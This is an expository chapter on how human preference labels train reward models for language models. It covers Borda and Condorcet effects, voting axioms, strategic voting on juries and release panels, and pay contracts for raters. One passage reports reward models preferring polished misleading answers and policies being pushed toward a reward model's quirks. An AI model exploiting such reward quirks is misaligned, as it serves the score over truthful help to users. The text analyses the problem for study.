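If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Public leaderboards use the same formula to rank whole models.

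Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. For a prompt with $K$ ranked answers, Ouyang and colleagues minimise the loss

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\bigr),$$

where the sum covers all the pairs and $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred to $y_l$. If the preferred answer leads by two points, that pair contributes 0.13 to the sum. If it trails by two points, it contributes 2.13, so a confident wrong prediction costs far more than a confident right one saves.

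A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but they all come from one person on one occasion, so they carry much less information than 36 separate judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each answer was used in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing each prompt's pairs together.

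A reward model can pool the judgments of many raters even if each pair has only one rater. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one answer that asks for a child's weight before giving a dose and one that doesn't, and a different rater judges each pair. In 650 of them, the rater prefers the answer that asks. A reward model that uses only this feature fits the data best if it scores the answer that asks $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62 points, higher. It then ranks that answer first in all 1,000 pairs, including the 350 where the rater chose the other one. If asking is better, the model ranks every pair correctly, compared with 65% for the raters.

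If 65% of raters choose the more polished answer whether or not its dose is correct, the model learns to favour polish. In its standard form, the model receives no information about who judged each pair, so it can't learn to give a pharmacist's choices more weight. It also can't generalise from the raters who recognised the correct dose unless it can distinguish correct doses from wrong ones across different answers.

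Some evidence suggests that pooling raters' choices works. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned therefore applied across raters, though these figures measure how well they predicted preferences rather than how well they identified better answers. Bai and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy by testing their reward model on pairs for which researchers had already decided which answer was more helpful, honest or harmless. The model chose that answer 86% of the time, while people averaged 75% on the same set in another laboratory's test. Some of the model's performance may come from what it learned from ordinary text before it was trained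 on comparisons.

In each of its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a thorough, sophisticated answer containing misleading information to an admission of ignorance. One of these answers neatly explained American presidential elections but gave the wrong number of electors.

Step 5 of the training can make such mistakes worse, because it pushes the policy toward whatever answers the reward model scores highly. Bai and colleagues measured this by training two reward models on separate halves of the data, then training a policy against one and scoring its answers with the other. The two reward models largely agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used to train the policy gave higher scores, evidently in part because of its own quirks. This check can't catch errors that raters in both halves share.

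### How the fitted scores can overrule a majority

Suppose raters compare answers A, B and C in pairs, and every pair comes up equally often. If 55% of the raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, then A is the Condorcet winner, since 55% prefer it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda score, because 100 such raters would give B 145 points, A 110 and C 45.

The reward model also puts B first, provided it can give each answer any score. At the best fit, a small change in an answer's score no longer improves the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each answer $i$,

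$$\sum_{k\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_k)=\sum_{k\neq i}\Pr(i\text{ preferred to }k).$$

The right-hand side is the share of raters who prefer $i$ to each rival, summed over the rivals. This total equals $i$'s Borda count divided by the number of raters. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of this total. Of two answers, the one with the higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each common rival and a better than even chance of beating the other, so its predicted total is higher. The scores therefore rank the answers by Borda count. Xiao and colleagues credit this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

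In the example, the fitted scores are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 55% | 37% |
| A with C | 55% | 73% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks A and B in the wrong order because no three scores can reproduce these three percentages. Everyone prefers B to C, which pushes their scores apart, but A is only slightly ahead of either. Without C, the model would have matched the 55% exactly and put A first, so an answer that no rater ranks first can change which of the others wins.

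Whether B is the right choice depends on why the raters disagree. If the 45% noticed that A gives a dangerous dose, B is the better answer, and the Borda order ranks it first even though most raters missed the problem. The 45% ranked A below even C, so A loses more points than if they had ranked it second. But the rankings would be the same if the 45% were wrong about the dose.

Condorcet's model of independent errors gives little support to B. With 100 raters, A is more likely than B to be the best answer unless each rater gets a pair right less than about 51% of the time. But independent errors would scatter the raters over all six possible rankings. If 100 people produce only two rankings, the two groups probably differ systematically in what they notice or what they like. The developer would learn more from asking a few raters in each group for their reasons than from using a better formula.

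If the difference is one of taste, no fact makes either answer correct. A is the right choice if the developer wants the answer most people prefer. If the aim is the highest average satisfaction, the right choice depends on how strongly people feel, which their rankings don't show. Suppose the 55% who prefer A would give it a 10 and B a 9, while the others would give B a 10 and A a 0. B then averages 9.5 and A 5.5. The rankings would be the same if the 55% instead gave B a 2 and the others gave A a 9, but A would then average 9.6 and B 5.6.

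Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this missing information can lower average satisfaction. In their model, a user's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each user's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry formula with a steepness $\beta$. At $\beta=5$, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. At that steepness, if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction. When $\beta$ is large, the Borda order guarantees at most about half as much as the best method does. These are worst cases, so typical losses could be much smaller.

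### Whether single labels restore majority rule

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward models by requirements, or axioms, from voting theory. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. The model in the A, B, C example violates this requirement, because it ranks the answers B, A, C and the majority ranks them A, B, C. *Pareto optimality* requires the rule to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers the first.

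If every rater prefers one answer to another, a reward model that can give each answer any score will rank the preferred answer higher. Ge and colleagues show that this can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features. In their proof, answer A is nearly identical to answer B but has slightly less of feature 1 and slightly more of feature 2. One group of raters prefers A because they value feature 2 highly, and the other group prefers A because they dislike feature 1. But the fitted weights depend mainly on other answers with much larger differences, and those lead the model to reward feature 1. The model therefore ranks B above A, even though every rater prefers A.

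The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of similar losses. Real reward models are neural networks, which are more flexible, but Ge and colleagues point out that the last step of such a network can be a weighted sum of features that earlier layers compute. Their result applies if those layers stay fixed. If training can change the features too, the network has more room to avoid the failure, but the proof doesn't show how often it would.

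Xiao and colleagues reply that the criticism overlooks how developers collect data. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of answers to a prompt. The recorded preference for a pair is then either 0% or 100%, and an answer's Borda count is the number of rivals it beat. An answer that beat all its rivals has the most wins, so the reward model ranks it first. They prove that under this assumption the model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and always finds a Condorcet winner if the data contain one.

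In this theorem, however, the majority for each pair is a single person. Suppose three randomly chosen raters each judge one pair in the example. The rater who compares A with B prefers B 45% of the time, and B always beats C, so B wins both its comparisons 45% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time. In the remaining cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the model gives all three the same score. B is therefore recorded as the Condorcet winner more often than A, although A would win a vote of all the raters. If one person ranks all three answers, as in InstructGPT, A comes first 55% of the time.

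The assumption also fits poorly with pooling across prompts. If A, B and C stand for kinds of answer that recur in thousands of prompts, about 55% of the labels comparing A's kind with B's will favor A's, even though each pair has only one label. The reward model has to fit one set of scores to all these prompts, which brings back the Borda order. The theorem avoids this by letting the model score the answers to each prompt independently of other prompts, but a model that did only that would learn nothing about new prompts.

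For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose training only on the majority's choice. The model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule) and picks A in the example. This meets all the axioms they consider if every rater has ranked all the answers and the scores are unconstrained. But the rule treats a 51–49 split like a unanimous vote, and if the 45% have spotted a dangerous dose, it picks the dangerous answer. Ge and colleagues accept that fitting a statistical model suits raters who are all estimating one truth, and they offer the axioms for cases where people legitimately want different things. Breaking majority consistency is therefore not necessarily a fault when a developer is looking for the correct dose.

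### Comparisons and scores

Raters could also score each answer separately. A score tells the developer roughly how good an answer is, whereas a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, even if both are bad. But people use scales differently, and a 4 from a strict rater may indicate a better answer than a 5 from a generous one.

Scores and rankings can contradict each other. According to Zhao and colleagues, a study of feedback for language models by Bansal, Dang and Grover found that the two disagreed on a substantial fraction of items, even when the same people supplied both. A rater might score a long answer highly on its own, for example, then prefer a shorter one after seeing that it covers the same points. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judgement is more accurate.

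Zhao and colleagues compared scoring with pairwise comparison under unusually controlled conditions, though with Chinese paintings rather than AI outputs. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three categories, each scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, so that a painting with a 4 beat one with a 3, and measured agreement on the same pairs.

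| Measure | Direct comparisons | Comparisons derived from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

The experts used the scale differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%, although they had all seen reference paintings for each score. The comparisons may also have benefited from coming later, because the experts already knew the paintings.

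Kappa measures agreement, and paintings have no correct ranking to check against. The study's closest substitute was a rough division into good, medium and poor paintings, which experts reached through discussion. Rankings from comparisons put a painting from each group in the experts' order 92% of the time, and rankings from scores did so 86% of the time. If the discussion reflected the same tastes as the judgements, though, these percentages also partly measure agreement.

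The comparisons also took 108 of the 115 hours of expert time, mainly because each expert made 612 comparisons but scored only 50 paintings. Each expert spent about seven hours comparing and half an hour scoring. The ranking from three experts' scores correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores, while the ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The two correlations use different reference rankings and measure only stability. Still, a developer who pays by the hour might do better with several people giving scores than with one person making hundreds of comparisons.

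More detailed scores are most useful if the developer does more than average them. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowd workers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 people to predict how the other 19 had answered, either by averaging the answers and adjusting towards a prior estimate, or by learning from earlier questions how to combine them. The learned method barely helped when answers were reduced to two options. It needed about 44% fewer people to match averaging when the scale had five points, and about 54% fewer when it had all eleven.

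Averaging ignores useful information when used to estimate how many people would give a score of, say, 3 or less. It counts only whether each score is 3 or less, so a 4 and an 11 are treated the same. A learned method can use the fact that a 4 is close to the cutoff.

This study predicted how opinion divides, and its questions had no correct answers. The method might transfer to judgements of tone, where a developer wants to know what users would think, but it needs earlier questions that many people have answered. It is less clear whether the method would help find a factual error that only one rater has noticed.

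### Which pairs to show

With 100 answers there are 4,950 possible pairs, and comparing many of them adds little information because one answer is almost certain to win. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several ways to select more informative pairs.

Their most efficient method is based on Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar results. It starts with random pairs and updates each item's rating after every round. It then estimates the probability $p$ that one item would beat another and favours pairs with a high $p(1-p)$. This value is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning. The method stops when no informative pairs remain.

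In simulations with 100 items, a method that collects comparisons in rounds needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual approach, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' true values more accurately than this method did. Working in rounds delays the developer, because each round has to finish before the next can begin.

The raters were simulated, and their errors followed a formula much like the one the method uses for its predictions. Real raters may find close pairs disproportionately hard. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, even researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, compared with about 80% on the easiest. If raters judge by length or style when they can't see a real difference, a method that seeks out close pairs will collect many judgements made on that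 basis.

Selecting pairs can also change the winner, because the Borda result assumes that every pair comes up equally often. In the example with A, B and C, everyone prefers B to C, so a method that avoids predictable pairs would soon stop showing that one. But B leads A because of those wins. If B and C meet less than an eighth as often as the other pairs, the fitted model puts A first, although no rater has changed their judgement. A developer using such a method should therefore keep some comparisons of every kind and give the rarer ones more weight in the fit.

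## Jurors who vote against their own evidence

The methods described so far mostly take raters' reports as sincere judgements. Economists who study juries have found a reason to doubt this even when nobody wants to deceive. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) considered voters who all want the better of two alternatives and each have some private information about which it is. They showed that voting sincerely may not be a *Nash equilibrium* for everyone, meaning a set of strategies in which no one can do better by changing only their own. If the others vote sincerely, a voter may serve the shared goal best by voting for the alternative that looks worse on her own information.

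*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) explains that jurors can vote against their own evidence when their preference between two alternatives depends on a fact they are unsure of. This can't happen when they already know which alternative they prefer, since a vote for the other one can only hurt them.

### What a decisive voter should infer

Suppose three reviewers at an AI company vote on whether to release a new version of a chatbot, and the majority decides. Before testing, the version is equally likely to be faulty or sound. Each reviewer tests it separately. A test finds a problem in a faulty version 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on a sound one 10% of the time. The reviewers consider releasing a faulty version as bad as holding back a sound one.

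If a reviewer's test finds nothing, the probability that the version is faulty is $0.4/(0.4+0.9)$, or 31%, so her sincere vote is to release it.

But her vote changes the result only if the other two disagree. If they vote sincerely, one of them has then found a problem and the other hasn't. Adding their evidence to her own, the odds that the version is faulty are

$$\frac{0.6}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.9}\times\frac{0.4}{0.9}\approx1.19,$$

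which is a probability of 54%. In the only situation where her vote matters, she should vote to reject. In every other situation it makes no difference how she votes, so she should always vote to reject, whatever her own test finds.

Her insincere vote helps the panel. With three sincere votes, the panel decides correctly 81.0% of the time. If one reviewer always votes to reject and the other two vote sincerely, that rises to 82.5%. But if all three follow the same reasoning, they reject every version and are right only half the time. *Jury Theorems* points out that the reasoning can't apply to everyone at once, because it depends on the others voting sincerely.

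The example works because finding a problem is much stronger evidence of a fault than a clean test is of its absence. If both kinds of signal were right 70% of the time, the other two votes would cancel out and the reviewer could go by her own test. When the signals are unequal, the case for voting against her own test gets stronger as the panel grows. With eleven reviewers, a decisive voter knows that five others found a problem and five didn't, which makes the version 98% likely to be faulty even if her own test was clean. According to *Committee decisions*, voting purely on one's own information is usually not an equilibrium in a large jury.

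The company could also change the rule. If one vote is enough to reject a version, sincere voting leads to the right decision 83.3% of the time, and no reviewer has a reason to vote otherwise. A vote to release now matters only when the other two reviewers have also found nothing. *Jury Theorems* reports that economists have generally found solutions of this kind, in which a suitable aggregation rule makes sincere voting rational again.

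### Why shared goals limit the damage

Strategic voting need not make a panel less accurate. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that when voters share a goal and sincere voting works well, some equilibrium does at least as well.

Some combination of voting strategies gives the panel its highest chance of a correct decision. Since all the members want the same thing, any member who could do better by changing only her own strategy would also improve the panel's chances. No change can improve on the best combination, so it is an equilibrium. Sincere voting is one of the possible combinations, so it can't be better than this equilibrium.

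The panel still has to find a voting strategy that improves its accuracy. In the example, the reviewers gain 1.5 percentage points if they agree on which of them will always vote to reject. Without such an agreement, they might each randomly switch some of their votes from "release" to "reject" after a clean test. The best switching rate is about 2%, which improves the panel's accuracy by only about 0.05 points. Some equilibria are also useless. For example, if everyone always votes to release, no single reviewer can change the result, so none has a reason to vote differently.

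When members may abstain, the best equilibrium can be much better than everyone voting sincerely. In the example of the child's medicine, the four raters who are guessing would abstain and leave the decision to the pharmacist, provided they recognise how little they know. In laboratory elections, voters with moderately precise signals have tended to trust those signals too much, so their groups used their information poorly.

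### Unanimous verdicts

Many legal systems require a jury to be unanimous before it convicts. The usual justification is that unanimity protects innocent defendants, even though it lets more guilty ones go free. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that strategic voting undermines this justification.

Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each of twelve jurors has a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the jurors vote sincerely and conviction requires a unanimous vote, the jury convicts about one in 1.9 million innocent defendants, but only 1.4% of guilty ones.

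The vote of a juror whose own signal points to innocence matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict. If those eleven voted according to their own signals, the odds of guilt are nearly 4,800 to 1, so she should vote to convict too. But if every juror reasons this way, the votes carry no information. In the equilibrium where all jurors use the same strategy, those with an innocent signal therefore vote to convict only some of the time.

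Let $p$ be the accuracy of the signals, $n$ the number of jurors and $s$ the probability that a juror votes to convict despite an innocent signal. A juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability $g=p+(1-p)s$ and an innocent one with probability $h=(1-p)+ps$. A juror who wants to convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence will be willing to vote either way if

$$(1-p)\,g^{\,n-1}=p\,h^{\,n-1}.$$

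The left-hand side is the weight of the evidence for guilt when the juror is decisive and has an innocent signal, and the right-hand side is the weight for innocence. Solving for $s$ with $p=0.7$ gives the first column of figures below. The majority columns assume that jurors vote sincerely, which is an equilibrium here. In those columns, a conviction takes two votes out of three, four out of six or seven out of twelve.

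| Jurors | Vote to convict despite an innocent signal (unanimity) | Innocent convicted: unanimity | Innocent convicted: majority | Guilty acquitted: unanimity | Guilty acquitted: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14.1% | 21.6% | 49.9% | 21.6% |
| 6 | 65% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 48.5% | 25.6% |
| 12 | 82% | 20.7% | 3.9% | 47.8% | 11.8% |

With three jurors, a unanimity rule still convicts fewer innocent defendants than majority rule. With six or twelve, it convicts more innocent defendants and also acquits more guilty ones. The rate of wrongful convictions under unanimity rises with jury size and approaches 23% in very large juries, whereas both error rates under majority rule approach zero.

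Real jurors should require more than guilt being more likely than not. If twelve jurors who must be unanimous to convict each want to be at least 90% sure of guilt, they convict about 0.5% of innocent defendants and acquit about 86% of guilty ones. That rate of wrongful conviction is low, but still thousands of times higher than under sincere voting.

A company that releases a model only if every reviewer signs off is using the same rule as a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A reviewer with a mild doubt may reason that her refusal matters only if all her colleagues were satisfied, and so sign despite her doubt. If several reviewers have the same doubt, each may sign for this reason, and the company sees a unanimous approval without learning of their doubts.

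The result depends on the model's assumptions that jurors don't talk to each other and that a single vote for innocence acquits the defendant. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity by allowing for communication and mistrials. If jurors can share their signals before the vote, they no longer have to infer them by assuming their own vote is decisive.

The possibility of a mistrial can give jurors a reason to vote sincerely. Suppose three jurors have signals that are each right 70% of the time, both conviction and acquittal require unanimity, and a split leads to a new trial before three new jurors with fresh signals. If one juror has an innocent signal and the other two vote to convict, joining them produces a conviction that is right 70% of the time. Voting to acquit leaves the decision to a later jury, and when sincere jurors agree, they are right 92.7%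 of the time. She should therefore vote sincerely. But only 37% of such trials end in a verdict, and real retrials reuse much of the same evidence, so a second jury may share the first one's errors.

### Juries in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested these predictions on groups of three and six people who made a jury-like decision. Some groups needed a majority for the equivalent of a conviction, and others needed a unanimous vote. The study also varied whether the groups deliberated before voting.

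Under unanimity, a large fraction of the subjects voted for "conviction" even though their private information pointed to "innocence". This roughly matches the theory. It is the experiment's most important finding for rater panels because it shows that ordinary people sometimes vote against their own evidence when the rule gives them a reason to. It doesn't show that they calculated probabilities, since some may have felt that a lone vote for innocence shouldn't block the group.

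The group decisions fit the theory less well. Unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument.

Jurors can vote strategically and still produce this result, because the theory's prediction is sensitive to how often they vote against their signals. With six jurors and signals that are right 70% of the time, unanimity convicts more innocent defendants than majority rule only if at least 49% of jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict. In equilibrium, 65% of them do. If only 45% did, unanimity would convict 5.4% of innocent defendants, compared with 7.0% under sincere majority voting.

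Careless votes widen the gap in wrongful convictions between majority rule and unanimity. If each of the six jurors mistakenly votes against their own signal 10% of the time, majority rule convicts 10.7% of innocent defendants instead of 7.0%. Under unanimity, a single careless vote to acquit prevents a wrongful conviction. A developer who mainly fears releasing a harmful model could therefore have good reason to require unanimous approval, even from reviewers who sometimes vote strategically, though this rule would also reject many sound models.

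### Split votes among three candidates

With three or more candidates, voters who want the same thing can lose by splitting their votes. Suppose 700 raters choose among answers A, B and C. C is the worst, but 300 raters are fooled by its polish and always pick it. The other 400 know that C is bad and want the better of A and B. Each of them has a signal about which of the two is better, and it is right 70% of the time.

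If A is the better answer and everyone votes for the one they believe is best, A gets about 280 votes, B about 120 and C 300. C wins more than 98% of the time, although most raters know it is the worst. The 400 could prevent this by all voting for A, or all voting for B, but then they ignore their signals and choose the better answer only half the time. Plurality voting makes it hard for them to both defeat C and use their information.

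Approval voting lets the 400 raters defeat C and still use their signals to choose between A and B. If 200 of them tick both A and B and the other 200 tick only the one their signal favours, A gets about 340 ticks, C 300 and B about 260. The raters who tick both give A enough ticks to beat C, and the others put A ahead of B. The split needn't be exact, since A almost always wins if anywhere from 150 to 350 of the 400 tick both. If all 400 did so, A and B would tie.

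Approval voting can't be worse than plurality for voters who share a goal, as long as they find their best equilibrium. This follows from McLennan's argument, because voters who may tick several answers may also tick just one, so they can still use any plan that works under plurality.

In a more general analysis of such divided majorities, Bouton and Castanheira showed in 2012 that when members of the majority disagree only because they have different information, approval voting in a large election leads to the result that fully informed and coordinated voters would reach, while plurality may not. In a later laboratory experiment with Llorente-Saguer, they found strong evidence of strategic voting, and better results under approval voting than under plurality. Ahn and Oliveros proved in 2016 that, among voters with common goals and private information, the best equilibrium under approval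 voting is at least as good as the best one under any rule that awards fixed points by position, such as the Borda count.

In the earlier case for approval voting, raters ticked two answers because they couldn't decide between them. These results add another reason, which is that a rater may tick B as well as A, despite thinking A better, because she fears C will win. A developer who gives short lists more weight, assuming they come from better-informed raters, would misread her longer list as a sign that she knew less. The 300 raters who tick only C would also gain the most from that weighting.

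### When information costs effort

Jurors in all these examples receive their signals without effort, but a rater has to check an answer to know whether it is correct. The whole panel benefits from the work that one rater puts into checking.

Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time after checking and 50% of the time otherwise. Checking then improves the panel's accuracy by 20 percentage points multiplied by the chance that this rater's vote decides the outcome. If all the other raters check, the gain is 5.3 points on a panel of five, 2.7 on a panel of nine and 0.6 on a panel of twenty-one.

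If the effort of checking is worth 5% of what a correct decision is worth to each rater, checking is worthwhile for everyone on a panel of five, and the majority is right 83.7% of the time. On a panel of nine, checking is worthwhile for a rater only if at most three others check. So four raters check, five guess, and the majority is right only 71.4% of the time, barely more often than one careful rater.

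On a panel of nine, the five guesses tend to cancel out, but they still add enough noise to overturn many of the decisions that the four careful raters would have got right. *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin* (2014) describes the more hopeful view that the roughly random opinions of poorly informed voters cancel out. If raters who haven't checked abstain, five of the nine have reason to check, and accuracy returns to 83.7%. In some economic models, an oversized committee also does little harm if the benefit of each further signal falls quickly enough.

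*Jury Theorems* mentions a psychological version of the problem, in which members of a large, anonymous group may feel less responsible and put less effort into their judgements. The opposite can also happen if a larger group improves discussion and motivates its members. A developer who adds raters should therefore check whether each one still spends as long on the task.

### Which raters would reason this way

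To vote like a strategic juror, a rater must have a stake in the result, know how the panel combines its votes, and have some idea of what her colleagues' votes imply about the candidates.

An internal release panel may meet all these conditions. Its members know whether one objection blocks a release, will live with the consequences, and often know what each colleague has tested. On a small panel, a single vote is also quite likely to decide the outcome. If five members are each right 70% of the time, any four of them split evenly in 26% of cases, leaving the decision to the fifth.

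A rater paid per comparison usually has no stake in which answer wins and doesn't know how the developer uses the reports. Most comparisons for InstructGPT had only one rater, so there were no other votes on that pair to reason about. The reward model later combined thousands of these labels, but a rater could hardly work out when one label would change its scores. Such a rater may be careless or biased, but is unlikely to vote against her own evidence to help the panel.

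Other raters care about the outcome but don't know the voting rule. A pharmacist who judges medical answers for a developer may care a great deal about children getting the right dose. If nobody has told her how many colleagues will see the same answers or how the votes are counted, the best she can do is report what she thinks.

Even people who meet all the conditions may vote sincerely. *Jury Theorems* notes that they may be unable or unwilling to strategise, and that many people value honesty or expressing their own opinion for its own sake. In a large electorate, a slight preference for honesty is enough to outweigh the tiny chance of deciding the result. A slight preference is less likely to be enough on a panel of five, where that chance is one in four.

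A company that suspects its reviewers of voting strategically can ask them to write down and share their test results before anyone votes. In the example with three reviewers, if one test finds a problem and the other two don't, the version is 54% likely to be faulty. Once all three reviewers know this, they have the same reason to reject it and don't have to guess what a colleague's vote meant.

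## Paying raters for careful work

A paid rater of training data has a simpler reason to be careless than a juror whose vote rarely decides the verdict. The company pays the rater for each comparison whether or not the better answer wins, and careful reading takes time. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. One person chooses how much effort to make, while someone else, who can't see the effort, suffers most of the harm if it is too low.

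That cost can be large. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with language models at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several. The study had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers, partly because of inattention, but still had to pay them. That raised the price of 100 usable examples from \$40.98 to \$93.33. Local students would have been cheaper at \$68.75, and they were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

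Throwing out bad work gives raters no reason to take care if they are still paid for it. Two related studies look for contracts that give them one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a company should check and pay people who label preference data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory and tests a way of choosing gold questions (those with known answers).

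### A bonus for passing a test

Both studies use a five-step principal-agent model, in which the company is the principal and the rater is the agent.

1. The company offers a base payment, a bonus and a test for earning the bonus.
2. The rater accepts if the offer is at least as good as their other options.
3. The rater chooses a level of care $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the share of pairs they judge properly. On the other pairs they toss a coin. Care costs them effort $E(\eta)$, and each further increase in care costs at least as much as the one before.
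4. The company sees the labels but not $\eta$. It checks $n$ labels and estimates $\eta$ from them.
5. If the estimate passes the test, the company pays the bonus.

The rater chooses the level of care that maximises the value of the expected pay minus $E(\eta)$. The company wants to maximise the value of the data minus the pay, so it has to predict how the rater will respond to each contract.

Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of gold questions right and a guesser gets 50%. The rater values the effort of judging the whole batch carefully at \$10. The company pays a \$12 bonus to anyone who gets at least 80% of the gold questions right. A rater who guesses gains the \$10 of saved effort minus the expected loss of bonus.

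| Gold questions | Right answers needed | Careful rater passes | Guesser passes | Gain from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95.0% | 50.0% | \$4.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 97.7% | 18.8% | \$0.52 |
| 10 | 8 | 98.8% | 5.5% | −\$1.21 |
| 20 | 16 | 99.7% | 0.6% | −\$1.90 |

So with this bonus, five gold questions are too few to deter guessing, but ten are enough. The company could also deter guessing with a single gold question by raising the bonus above \$22.22 and lowering the base payment. But then one careful rater in twenty would lose the whole bonus by chance, and raters who dislike risk would want higher average pay to accept that.

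Raters can also judge only some of the pairs carefully. If effort rises in proportion to care, a rater facing 20 gold questions and an 80% pass mark does best by judging about 88% of pairs carefully, which still wins the bonus about 95% of the time. With 100 gold questions and the same pass mark, that share falls to about 81%. With still more questions, it approaches 67%, the level at which a rater gets exactly 80% right on average. More questions make the result more predictable, so the rater can safely aim closer to the pass mark. A company that adds gold questions therefore has to raise the pass mark too if it wants raters to stay as careful.

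### How fast the loss shrinks

Liu and co-authors compare these contracts with an ideal one, in which the company can see $\eta$ and pay for it directly. The loss from imperfect monitoring is how much worse off the company is than under the ideal contract. Liu and colleagues prove that, for large $n$, this loss shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}\ \text{ with a bonus},\qquad \frac{1}{n}\ \text{ with linear pay}.$$

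Linear pay rises steadily with the share of checks the rater passes. No contract can make the loss shrink faster than $1/n$. If these formulas held exactly from 100 checks onwards, halving the loss at 100 checks would take 200 checks in total with linear pay and about 320 with a bonus. The formulas don't give the size of the loss at the start, so they don't show which contract is better with only 20 checks.

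The loss shrinks slowly under a bonus because raters aim just above the pass mark, so even a rater who takes exactly as much care as the company wants will sometimes fail. In 2023 Frick and colleagues found a much faster, exponential rate for raters who can choose only among a few fixed levels of care and so can't lower their effort to just above the mark. But people can always be slightly less careful, so the slower rate seems more realistic.

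Liu and colleagues point out in the gold-question study that linear pay has a disadvantage too, because it gives the company less control than a pass mark does over how carefully a rater works.

All of this loss comes from raters' dislike of uncertain pay. If a rater cared only about average earnings, the right linear contract would match the ideal one, even with a single check. The model also assumes that the company knows how much the rater dislikes effort and risk. A company with hundreds of raters won't know this about each of them, and would probably have to find a workable bonus by trial and error.

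### Careful raters disagree too

In the example, a careful rater almost always gives the expected answer. That is often untrue of preference labels, because careful people can prefer different answers. Suppose a share $p$ of careful raters prefer the first of two answers, and the expert who checks the labels prefers it with probability $p_e$. A rater with level of care $\eta$ then agrees with the expert with probability

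$$\tfrac12+2\eta\,(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12).$$

If a fully careful rater and the expert are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of two-way choices. A guesser agrees with the expert 50% of the time. About 13 checks are enough to tell the careful rater from the guesser, with an error rate of roughly 5% either way. If the careful rater and the expert are each right 70% of the time, they agree only 58% of the time, and the same reliability takes about 420 checks.

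Liu and colleagues estimated the size of the problem on four real sets of preference data, assuming an ideal checker who knows exactly how opinions divide among careful raters on every pair. On three of the sets, even this checker would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses raters weekly, experts would have to check a few hundred of each rater's labels every week. The company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

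The alternative they propose is to show raters some pairs twice. A guesser gives the same answer both times only half the time, whereas a careful rater should nearly always repeat it, however much other people disagree. In their calculations, this usually needed fewer checks than comparison with an expert, especially where opinion was closely divided. (Ghafouri and colleagues recommended repeats for a similar reason.)

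The weak point is the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass with hardly any reading.

### Gold questions that look like ordinary ones

Gold questions can catch a rater who just picks the longer answer, if the longer answer is sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for these questions from their model. The correct answers should be nearly certain, because otherwise a thoughtful rater with a different opinion may be marked wrong. The questions should also look like the others, because raters who can recognise them will work carefully only on those.

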